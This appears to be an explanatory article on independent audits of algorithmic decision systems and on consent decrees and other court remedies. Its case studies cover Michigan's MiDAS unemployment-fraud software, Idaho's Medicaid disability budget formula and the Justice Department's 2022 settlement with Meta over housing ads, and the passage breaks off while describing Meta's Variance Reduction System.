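# Independent audits of high-stakes AI systems and court-ordered remedies when they fail

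## What an audit and a consent decree are

In an independent audit, someone other than a system's owner tests a stated claim or rule against evidence and reports a finding. A consent decree, or consent judgment, is a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can therefore enforce. Both are older than artificial intelligence. Auditors have long checked company accounts, and American courts have used decrees to reform prisons, school systems, public housing and child welfare agencies, as the Congressional Research Service describes in its analysis of *The Federal Consent Decree Fairness Act*.

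Regulators, courts and researchers now apply audits and consent decrees to software that helps decide who receives a disability benefit, who sees an advertisement for an apartment, whose job application a recruiter reads, or when a driverless car brakes. The owner of such a system claims that it is accurate, fair or safe, but people outside can rarely see enough to know. An audit can test that claim, and a court or regulator can order the owner to repair the system.

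### The parts of an audit

Definitions of an audit differ mainly in wording. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a systematic evaluation, often against criteria fixed beforehand. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that it must be independent and based on evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation, either of which an auditor may do. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the organization that runs it. Both require a claim, a standard, evidence, an auditor and some consequence.

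The claim is whatever the owner asserts or a rule demands. American carmakers, for example, publish fuel-economy figures, which the Environmental Protection Agency audits. Miles per gallon is easy to test, but nobody can test the claim "our hiring tool is fair" until somebody decides what result would count as unfair. That decision supplies the standard, and a standard written as a number in an order or rule is a compliance metric. AI auditing has few settled standards. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on AI audits, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and fewer than 5% of the documents cited an established standard or certification. About two thirds of the audits in that review were concepts or proposals, so the 5% figure reflects a young research field more than the audits that companies buy.

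A standard also has to assign the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the tool scores men and women alike, and asks how unlikely the results would be if that were true. Whoever wants to overturn the presumption carries the burden of proof. The cut-off for rejecting it determines how often the audit will fail a sound system. If the auditor has little data and the presumption favors the owner, a faulty system will often pass, so a pass is weak evidence that the system is sound.

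Evidence can be a system's outputs, its logs, its source code or interviews with staff. Its value depends partly on who handled it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades evidence by whether the system's owner, supplier or host could have altered a record without anyone noticing. Even an unaltered record can mislead a reader who treats evidence about one part of a system as evidence about the whole.

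The same paper grades auditors by who controls them. At the bottom, a team reviews its own work. Above that comes a second team under the same managers, and then a separate organization that the owner pays, which is how most third-party algorithmic audits work today. At the top, somebody other than the owner appoints and pays the auditor, who also has enforceable rights of access. Money is only one of the ties that matter, since reviewers who share tools or assumptions tend to miss the same faults. Let the owner's team miss a fault with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and the auditor with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

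*p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)*p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)).

If two checks each miss one fault in ten and their misses are unrelated, one fault in a hundred gets past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, between five and six faults in a hundred get past both.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) sets out three conditions for holding anyone to account: a forum can demand information, discuss it with the responsible party, and impose a sanction. Its oldest example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 allowed four barons to bring a grievance to the king and twenty-five to enforce the charter by force of arms. Many writers on AI auditing cover only the demand for information. On Kun's account, if nobody can act on an audit's findings, the system's owner remains unaccountable, however good the audit was.

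### Who starts an audit, and who pays

Writers use "third-party audit" in two senses, which causes confusion. Cen and Alur call a firm the owner hires an "external" auditor and reserve "third party" for auditors the owner did not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows an older convention, in which a third party is any ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit, even if the owner pays. Facebook hired the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, which counts as third-party work only in the second sense. It is more useful to ask who started the audit and who paid for it.

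Some auditors work without the owner's help. Their method descends from tests for housing discrimination, in which two people who match except in, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord. Researchers record whether the landlord treats them differently, and repeat the test with many pairs. Researchers now do much the same to websites, using automated accounts that pose as users. Journalists also audit systems from outside. In 2016 ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Raji and colleagues note that such work does not conventionally count as auditing. Yet it has caught things that official testers missed. The U.S. standards institute NIST tested facial recognition regularly for years, but it began measuring differences between demographic groups only after outside researchers had published their own audit, *Gender Shades*.

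An auditor hired by a system's owner can see non-public information, but on the owner's terms. Brundage and colleagues found that companies building the most capable AI models usually give outsiders this access under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that the developer can heavily influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

A law can require owners to have their systems audited. New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring software, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. In both cases the company still hires its own auditor, so the audits don't reach the highest grade of independence, although the European rules bar a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

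Monitoring under an order is a different job from auditing. A monitor is a person or firm that checks compliance with an order over time and reports to a court or government. *Consent decree explained*, from the City of Minneapolis, describes the usual arrangement in policing cases, where a monitoring team reports regularly to the court and the community. The monitor judges compliance against the text of the order, and the report goes first to a judge who can punish noncompliance.

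### Black-box and white-box access

An auditor testing software that scores job applications from 0 to 100 might have black-box or white-box access. With black-box access, she can only submit applications and read the scores. She might submit thousands of applications twice each, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. If the copies with women's names score lower, she has direct evidence about the system that employers use. With white-box access, she can also inspect the system's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and activations (the values it computes while handling an application). She might then discover that the model marks people down for gaps in employment, and that this lowers the scores of women who took time off to raise children.

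Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which means being able to query the system and see its outputs. Training data alone cannot show how a system will behave, because the same data can produce models that behave differently. Auditors can also use queries to test situations that have not yet come up, and querying leaves trade secrets mostly intact. Cen and Alur concede that black-box tests reveal nothing about what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully, and American law often depends on intent. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which spread more emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the training objectives could have questioned that choice much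 earlier.

Auditors' access to information depends partly on the law. Every established audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed, from nursing homes to company accounts, gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information. Outsiders who examine AI products often have no way to do so.

### Injunctions, settlements, decrees and agency orders

An audit finding binds nobody by itself. In the United States, several legal tools can turn it into a duty.

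An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, rather than to pay money. A judge can impose one on an unwilling defendant. It binds the parties, their officers, employees and lawyers, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. If the defendant disobeys, the party that won the injunction goes back to the judge to have it enforced.

A private settlement is a contract, so if one side breaks it, the other generally has to sue again. In *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life Ins. Co.* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that enforcing a settlement of a federal case ordinarily belongs in state court, unless the federal judge wrote the terms into the order of dismissal or kept jurisdiction over them.

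A consent decree is a settlement that a court can enforce without a second lawsuit. The parties negotiate it like a contract, and the judge then approves it and enters it as an order. Some agencies call it a consent order or, like the Minnesota Department of Human Rights, a court enforceable agreement. A decree can require much more than the law behind it. In *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004), for example, mothers in Texas had sued over a federal health care program for poor children. The statute required states in general terms to provide screening. The 1996 decree was about 80 pages long and even required officials to staff toll-free telephone lines and help callers with transport to appointments. Two years later the mothers complained that officials were not complying, and the officials answered that a court could act only if they had also broken the statute. The Supreme Court unanimously held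 that a court could enforce the decree as written because the officials had accepted it.

An agency order comes from a regulator, such as the Federal Trade Commission, acting under a statute, and often the company has consented to it. The agency enforces its own order, and members of the public usually cannot. Violating the order is contempt of court only if a judge has also ordered compliance. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes two recent rulings that changed the powers and independence of the agencies that issue these orders. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) moved certain civil penalties from agencies' in-house tribunals to courts with juries. *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026, ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president, so whether an agency enforces an old order may now depend more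 on who is president.

A defendant may sign a consent decree to avoid the time, expense and risk of a trial, as the Supreme Court noted in *United States v. Armour & Co.* (1971). In exchange, each side gives up something it might have won. The defendant also avoids a finding of fault that other plaintiffs could have used. The decree in *Armour* dated from 1920, when the government accused the country's five largest meatpackers of monopoly. They denied the essential charges and agreed to the decree on the same day. A consent decree therefore records what the defendant promised, but it is poor evidence that the accusation was true.

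What a party promised in a consent decree depends on the decree's wording. The meatpackers' decree barred Armour from dealing in groceries or owning any interest in a grocery business. Decades later Greyhound, which had subsidiaries in the retail food business, bought Armour, and the government objected that this defeated the decree's purpose. The Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the purchase did not violate the decree, because nothing within the document's "four corners" forbade a grocery business from owning Armour. What an order about an algorithm requires will likewise depend heavily on how the drafters define the system and the compliance metric.

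### Contempt of court

Contempt is disobedience to a court or its orders. Courts use civil contempt to make the defendant comply or to compensate the other side, and criminal contempt to punish past disobedience. A fine for each day of delay is the standard civil penalty, because the defendant can stop it by obeying. In extreme cases, a court can hand control of a police or jail department to someone else, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Everything You Need to Know about Consent Decrees*.

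Two Supreme Court decisions limit the use of contempt to enforce complicated orders. *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a bankruptcy case that Justia summarizes, held that civil contempt is available only where there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct, so vague drafting protects the defendant. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had announced fines of $100,000 for each violent breach of a strike injunction and $20,000 for each non-violent one, found more than 400 breaches, and fined the union over $64 million. The Supreme Court held that the roughly $52 million payable to the state and two counties was criminal punishment and required a jury trial, because the judge had in effect been policing a whole code of conduct. Orders about software are often similarly broad, so a large punitive fine for scattered violations may need a jury. A judge can still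 award compensation for breaches, or fine a company daily until it takes a specific step.

### How an order changes or ends

The parties can write an end date into a decree. If they don't, a federal rule lets either side ask for relief when continuing to apply the order would no longer be fair. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a party seeking a change must first show a significant shift in the facts or the law, such as an unforeseen obstacle that makes the decree unworkable. The judge in that case had already changed the decree once, in 1985, when it became clear that the planned jail would have too few cells. *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997) found that lower courts disagreed about whether this flexible test applied beyond public institutions, which left companies less sure of relief. Under *Frew*, once a state has met a decree's goals,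 the court should promptly return responsibility to the state's officials.

Still, old decrees can be hard to end or change. The meatpackers tried once to have theirs thrown out and twice to have it modified, but in 1971 it was still in force, unchanged. Worries about such long supervision led to a 2005 bill in Congress that would have set time limits on decrees against state and local governments.

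### Five questions for every case

The cases from 2013 to 2026 involve very different systems, from benefit formulas to frontier AI models. The same five questions apply to each:

1. What did the owner claim, or what did the rule require?
2. Who checked, and who chose and paid them?
3. What access did they have to the system, its records and its staff?
4. What measure separated a pass from a failure?
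5. What did a failure cost the owner, and who could make the owner pay?

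## Benefit algorithms in Michigan and Idaho

Michigan used software to accuse unemployed people of fraud, and Idaho used software to set care budgets for disabled adults. Both systems decided real cases well before outsiders could examine them properly. In Idaho, a lawsuit later provided most of the scrutiny that an audit would have. In Michigan, that scrutiny came from lawsuits, the state's auditor, the U.S. Department of Labor and a persistent congressman.

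### How MiDAS turned a wage record into a fraud finding

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live on October 1, 2013. It cost $47 million, according to FOX 17 (2016). The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency wanted quicker and better fraud decisions. One of its contractors also hoped automation would change an office culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quoted the contractor's advice and explained how the system worked.

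MiDAS first compared the reports claimants filed every two weeks with the wages employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to break those wages down by week. When an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in January and February, lost her job, and claimed benefits in March, MiDAS would show her earning $500 in every week, including the weeks for which she had truthfully reported no earnings. It would then flag the mismatch as possible fraud.

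MiDAS then sent claimants a questionnaire. Those who had chosen paperless contact got an email that told them to check their online account but did not mention fraud. Others got a letter at their last known address. MiDAS searched back six years, so some of these people had stopped drawing benefits years earlier. The form asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. If no answer arrived within 10 days (14 by post), the program recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if a claimant ticked "I needed the money", even if she had denied giving false information. Michigan law required intentional misrepresentation for a finding of fraud, but the software could not assess intent.

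After the finding, MiDAS sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty. The penalty was normally twice the alleged overpayment if that was under $500, and four times if it was more. Interest ran at 1% a month. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, though many learned of the debt only after the deadline. The agency could then take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs before Judge Lawson, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks in the spring of 2014. The agency charged her with an overpayment of $362 a week, or $4,706 in total, and a penalty of $18,824. Identical wages every week suggest averaging, as she argued. However, although she said she never saw the notices, someone had often logged in to her account, and she later admitted fraud in a consent judgment during her bankruptcy.

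### Why rare fraud produces many false accusations

Even a fairly accurate matching program will produce many false accusations if few claimants commit fraud. In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 claimants, 2%, or 2,000, commit fraud. The program flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claimants. It therefore flags 1,800 guilty people and 9,800 innocent ones, so 84% of the accusations are false, even though the program classifies 90% of each group correctly.

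In general, let *b* be the share of claimants who commit fraud (the base rate), *s* the share of fraudsters whom the program flags, and *f* the share of honest claimants whom it flags. The share of flagged people who are guilty is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A second check can fix such a program, but only if guilty and innocent people tend to respond to it differently. Failure to return a questionnaire is a poor check. If half of each group misses the questionnaire and the program treats silence as guilt, it finds 900 guilty people and 4,900 innocent ones guilty by default, so 84% of its accusations are still false. A clerk who asked employers for weekly wages would be much more accurate, because the clerk could clear people who had earned their money in other weeks.

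### What the reviews of MiDAS found

Claimants filed a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, in April 2015. In July the state's Auditor General, who is independent of the agency, reported that the agency was mishandling undeliverable mail. In August the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases. In November the U.S. Labor Department reported that the state had broken federal law. The department objected that the agency had found fraud without any employee weighing intent, had relied on estimated wages, and had not clearly told people what it suspected them of.

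In 2016, Michigan's Auditor General found that judges had affirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so that figure is weak evidence about everyone else. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the auditors also found a backlog of appeals, which peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The unemployment agency said it generally agreed with the auditors' findings.

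Michigan was slower to reopen old cases. The governor's office said that state law barred the state from reviewing cases more than a year old. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, replied that according to the Labor Department, the bar did not apply where the state had broken federal rules. He also warned that the state could lose the federal money used to run the program.

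By December 2016 the agency had rechecked 22,427 cases. It upheld 1,462 fraud findings and overturned 20,965, or 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the review began with cases the computer had decided and then moved on to those in which staff had played some part. The rechecked cases were therefore not a random sample of the roughly 53,600 that MiDAS had flagged.

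*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published that August by the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, gives the final count for 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The 93% figure is therefore right for the first batch, but 85% is the better estimate for all automated findings. The 44% reversal rate shows that human review can also produce wrong findings. Staff could decide cases with the same if-then rules as the software, and an employee who follows those rules will repeat their mistakes.

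A reversal usually meant that the state could not prove fraud, so these percentages don't measure how many of the accused had done nothing wrong. Requiring that proof is right before imposing a fourfold penalty. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on the claimant's silence, whatever the claimant had done. In the second batch, 72% of the reversals up to May 2017 involved averaged wages, and the agency dropped those cases unless the employer could supply weekly figures. The reviewers worked for the agency that had made the accusations, so any bias would probably have lowered the reversal rate.

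The review covered only people whom the agency had accused, so it could not show how much fraud MiDAS had missed or what share of honest claimants it had flagged. The number of automated cases also depends on the definition. In *Zynda*, the agency estimated that automation might account for only 14.8% of the findings, but its final count implies 64%.

### Zynda and Bauserman

The *Zynda* parties settled in February 2017. The state agreed to finish the review, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists the other terms. Trained staff would examine every potential fraud case. The agency would send notices by post as well as email, require employers to report wages in a form it could assign to particular weeks, and not collect while an appeal was pending. The agency pointed out that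 it had already adopted these practices in 2015, so the settlement mainly stopped it from dropping them. The published terms cover how staff must handle a case but set no maximum rate of wrongful findings.

The state also began refunding $20.8 million, but refunds do not compensate people for what they suffered in the meantime. Grant Bauserman collected benefits until March 2014. That December, the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency intercepted his tax refund in June 2015. It declared its findings "null and void" only on September 30, three weeks after he sued on behalf of himself and others.

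The agency answered that Bauserman had sued too late and that the state's unemployment law already gave claimants other remedies. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants had six months to act from the day the state first took their property. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the court held by four votes to three that people can win damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. Two of the dissenters objected that only the legislature may create a right to damages. At that stage the court had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so it did not decide whether MiDAS had worked as they described.

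The state settled that October. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million fund in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The judge congratulated the lawyers on winning full compensation or better for everyone they could represent, but the six-month rule had made that group much smaller. To qualify, a person had to have first lost money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2023), exactly six months before Bauserman filed. Anyone whose wages the agency had begun to garnish in 2014 therefore got nothing from the fund.

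Claimants who sued the contractors and individual officials did worse. In the *Cahoo* case, Judge Lawson found strong evidence that the procedures built into MiDAS fell short of basic due process, but he refused to let five people represent some 67,000 because the system had failed people in different ways. Some never got a notice, others got one they could not understand, and averaged wages affected only some. An auditor could still have counted all of these faults in one report. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains that the supervisors won too, because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of any clearly established law.

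### How Idaho's formula set a budget

Idaho used a tool that was little more than a spreadsheet to set budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who qualified for care in an institution but chose to live at home or in the community. Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes, paid for their support up to a yearly limit. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) describes how the state calculated that limit.

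An assessor interviewed the person, usually together with a guardian or relative, and ticked boxes on a form of about six pages. The choices for using the toilet, for example, were independent, supervision, assistance and total support. The software began with a fixed sum, called the constant, and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's budget for 2011 to 2012 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the budget to $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments. She had to plan her care within the final amount.

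In July 2011 Idaho changed the constant, variables and weights in its budget formula, and many participants' budgets fell, according to Midpage (2015). The notices gave the new amounts but no reasons. Participants sued, and Judge B. Lynn Winmill issued a preliminary injunction restoring their budgets to the earlier levels. The state could not cut them again until he had approved a proper notice and the state had made the documents behind its calculations available for copying.

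State officials argued on appeal that calculating a lower budget did not by itself take anything from anyone, so it triggered no right to a hearing. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the injunction in 2015. The judges reasoned that a lower budget meant fewer services in practice, and that a notice had to give the agency's reasons in enough detail for the person to prepare a reply, the Courthouse News Service reported.

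### How the secrecy defence fell

The state first disclosed the formula under an injunction. In a partial settlement, it then agreed to let participants and the general public inspect and copy its budget models and tools, including future versions. It could redact only personal details and legally privileged material.

Assessors also scored each person on a commercial test, the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. State officials let participants look at the questions and answers in the test booklet but not copy them, and kept the booklet out of appeal hearings. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said that copying would cost it a great deal of money and that people might coach one another for the test. This was in substance a trade-secret defence, although the judge treated it as a question of due process.

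Judge Winmill applied the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. A court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far better procedures would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Assessors copied scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets, so mistakes were likely, and nobody could prove one at a hearing without the booklet. He concluded that this risk outweighed the harm to the publisher. A protective order, which limits who may see a document, could reduce that harm, and so could releasing only the scoring pages. His solution let a person see the evidence in her own case without making the whole test public.

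### What the plaintiffs found in the data

Access to the records let the plaintiffs' lawyers and their expert check how the state had built the tool. Much of the damaging evidence came from the sworn testimony of Derrick Snow, the state's research analyst.

The state had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of those left, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and others had incomplete or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. Staff loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733. Nobody asked why at the time, but later analysis by both sides traced the problem to missing assessment data. Judge Winmill wrote that 66% of the original sample was lost, but that figure is correct only for the records left after the first 1,300 were removed. The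 loss was 79% of all 3,512 records.

The state replied that the remaining 733 records were still a statistically significant sample, but the more serious doubt was whether they resembled the missing ones. Snow himself had found that one region was substantially underrepresented, probably because its record-keeping had changed. If people in that region had different needs or costs, adding records from other regions would not have corrected the formula. The judge also inferred from the number of known errors that there were others nobody had found.

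Officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, but they had never counted how many people received inadequate budgets. They also knew they should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. When staff still reviewed disputed budgets by hand, they raised 62% of them. Because that rate covers only disputed budgets, it overstates the error among all participants, much as the rate from Michigan's appeals did. The state's best counterargument was that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. But one person's surplus does not pay for another's care, and the judge held that an average could not excuse hundreds of inadequate budgets.

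The lawsuit also hindered repairs. A program manager testified that the state had intended to test the tool regularly, but had stopped on legal advice during the case. A defendant has a reason not to look for faults, because evidence of them can help the other side.

### The order and the years after it

In March 2016 Judge Winmill held that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of their benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process. He gave the state 90 days to file four plans:

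1. Let participants see the relevant parts of the test booklet and use them in an appeal.
2. Find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut.
3. Define the "health and safety" standard for raising a budget, and say what documents would meet it.
4. Improve the tool and test its accuracy regularly.

The second and third plans dealt with an appeal process that few participants could manage alone. Almost 39% had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state paid nobody specifically to help with appeals. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined "health and safety", so an official reviewing a case applied her own idea of it, and the state did not have to explain a refusal to the participant. The judge left the parties to design a better formula. Their experts disagreed about how to fix the existing one, and he thought an agreement would work better than a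 remedy he imposed. He said he would impose one if they failed to agree.

He also awarded the plaintiffs $400,234 in lawyers' fees. The state had objected to paying for some of the time spent investigating the tool, but he held that understanding it was crucial to the case. Few people whose benefits an algorithm has cut could pay for such an investigation themselves.

A class settlement later in 2016 required the state to develop a new system with input from participants and their families, with the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs, helping to oversee the work. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outsider who assists the judge, to speed things up. As of November 2025 the state had still not put a fair replacement in place, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. "Fair" is the judgment of the plaintiffs' representative, but the appointment of a special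 master eight years after the settlement is good evidence of delay.

### What due process can and cannot deliver

The U.S. Constitution forbids states to take a person's property, including benefits she already receives, without due process of law. People in both states used that rule to challenge the algorithms. Idaho's participants won an explanation of each cut, a workable appeal, and access to the formula. In Michigan, claimants won clearer notices and a decision by a person. The rule binds only governments, so a job applicant rejected by a private vendor's hiring software would need another legal claim to demand its records.

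Challengers with access to evidence seem to win more often. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) coded 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among those that had ended, challengers with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of the gap, since lawyers pursue strong cases harder. Stewart also counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with a strong case can usually do.

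A fair hearing can correct one person's budget without showing whether the formula works for everyone else. Due process does protect against extreme inaccuracy. In Idaho, the judge found the tool so unreliable that its results were arbitrary. But he said he was not requiring perfection, and his order to test the tool set no acceptable error rate. A replacement could satisfy every rule about notices and appeals and still give a tenth of participants too small a budget. Detecting this would require comparing its budgets with the care that a representative group of people actually needed, and repeating the comparison as needs and prices changed.

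Caputo argues that American courts have long reviewed an agency's procedure more closely than the correctness of its decisions. He proposes that judges defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards of accuracy, fairness and quality. This would give agencies a reason to do the kind of testing that Idaho stopped on legal advice. It would also make the choice of standard and auditor critical, because a weak audit could protect a bad tool from the kind of inspection that revealed the flaws in Idaho's.

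### Whether to switch a faulty system off

Agencies have a serious argument for keeping a faulty system running while they repair it. MiDAS handled unemployment claims as well as fraud, and shutting it all down could have delayed payments to people who had just lost their jobs. Idaho had to set thousands of budgets every year, and without a formula, caseworkers would have set them by judgment, which is slower and can be just as uneven.

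Both states eventually stopped only the step that did the damage. Michigan switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and kept the rest of MiDAS. In Idaho, the injunction blocked the cuts but let the state keep assessing people and turning away those who no longer qualified. Delay cost Idaho money while the injunction held, because the state could not lower a budget without an approved notice. In Michigan, delay cost claimants money, because the state had been collecting from them for almost two years before it stopped. Bauserman's experience shows that even a timely protest did not always protect a tax refund.

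Weak checks on claims also cost money. State auditors later estimated that Michigan had paid $10.2 billion to people who were ineligible or possibly ineligible, largely during the pandemic, according to Bridge Michigan. In *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency replied that lawmakers of both parties had pressed it to pay quickly. Another audit found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time and may have missed $840 million, in part because it had not programmed MiDAS correctly, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported. In December 2023, more than eight years after it stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases, the agency was still using the system and expected to replace it in 2025.

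## Decrees on housing advertisements and rents: Meta and RealPage

Michigan's settlement and Idaho's order set no limit on how often the software could be wrong, but the U.S. Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, led to numerical targets. Meta had to make the audience that saw a housing advertisement more similar, by sex and race, to the audience the advertiser had asked to reach. RealPage makes the best-known software for recommending rents. Federal and state governments sought judgments that restrict the data such software may use but do not regulate the rents themselves.

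### How outsiders found the skew

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. Early criticism concerned the advertiser's choice. In 2016, ProPublica's reporters bought housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested Facebook's choice instead. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, and ran ads with different content at the same time, with the same budget and audience, so that the advertiser's targeting could not explain any difference in who saw them.

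Facebook told advertisers the sex and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race, so the researchers used location as a proxy for race. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race and address, to upload a list of 400,000 white voters from Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham and 400,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and other areas. If Facebook reported that a viewer was in Raleigh, that person was almost certainly one of the white voters. A second list swapped the areas so that a local difference, such as a preference for cheap houses, would not look like a racial one. About 10% of the ads' audience was outside the chosen areas, and the researchers could not classify those people.

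The housing ads offered homes for rent or for sale, and either luxury homes or ones in need of repair. The audience was over 72% Black for some of these ads and 51% Black for others. A control ad unrelated to housing also reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black, perhaps because more of the Black voters on the lists used Facebook. The evidence of bias was therefore the gap between ads that ran at the same time to the same list, not the uneven audience of any one ad. Audiences for job ads differed even more. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience as much as 90% male and 72% white, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

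Ali and colleagues found two causes. The first was price. Ads with very small daily budgets reached audiences that were over 55% male, while ads with large budgets reached audiences that were under 45% male, probably because other advertisers bid more for women. The second was Facebook's prediction of who would find an ad relevant. To isolate it, the researchers made photographs 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When the ads were open to any American adult, those with hidden images stereotypically of interest to men were shown to noticeably more men than those with hidden images stereotypically of interest to women. Users could not react to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and using them to decide who saw the ads.

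The study covered only the researchers' own ads and could not show how Facebook delivered housing ads in general, but it did cast doubt on the remedy then in place. Facebook had just settled several lawsuits by agreeing that advertisers could no longer target housing, job or credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. Ali and colleagues argued that this would not fix a skew that arose after the advertiser had made its choices. It might even make the skew matter more, because advertisers with fewer options would choose broader audiences and leave more of the selection to Facebook. A later audit supported their argument. It found that demographic bias persisted in Facebook's tools for finding similar users, despite the changes Facebook had agreed to, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

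### The 2022 settlement

The government's case began before the study came out, when an official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint against Facebook on August 13, 2018, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*. When the housing department brought charges in 2019, Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. The Justice Department sued on June 21, 2022, alleging that Meta's algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other traits protected by the Fair Housing Act. The court approved a settlement six days later.

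Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* That sum was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the settlement's other terms mattered far more. Meta had to stop offering housing advertisers its "Special Ad Audience" tool, which found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also could not offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly described or related to protected traits. Finally, it had to build a system to reduce the skew in delivery, called the Variance Reduction System, and agree with the department on how well the system had to work.

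The two sides reached that agreement in January 2023. The Justice Department then told the judge that the settlement would therefore run for its extended term, keeping Meta under court supervision until June 27, 2026.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system starts when an advertiser labels an ad as housing. Meta also looks for housing ads that lack the label and refuses to run them. For each labeled ad, Meta works out who could have seen it. This eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days.

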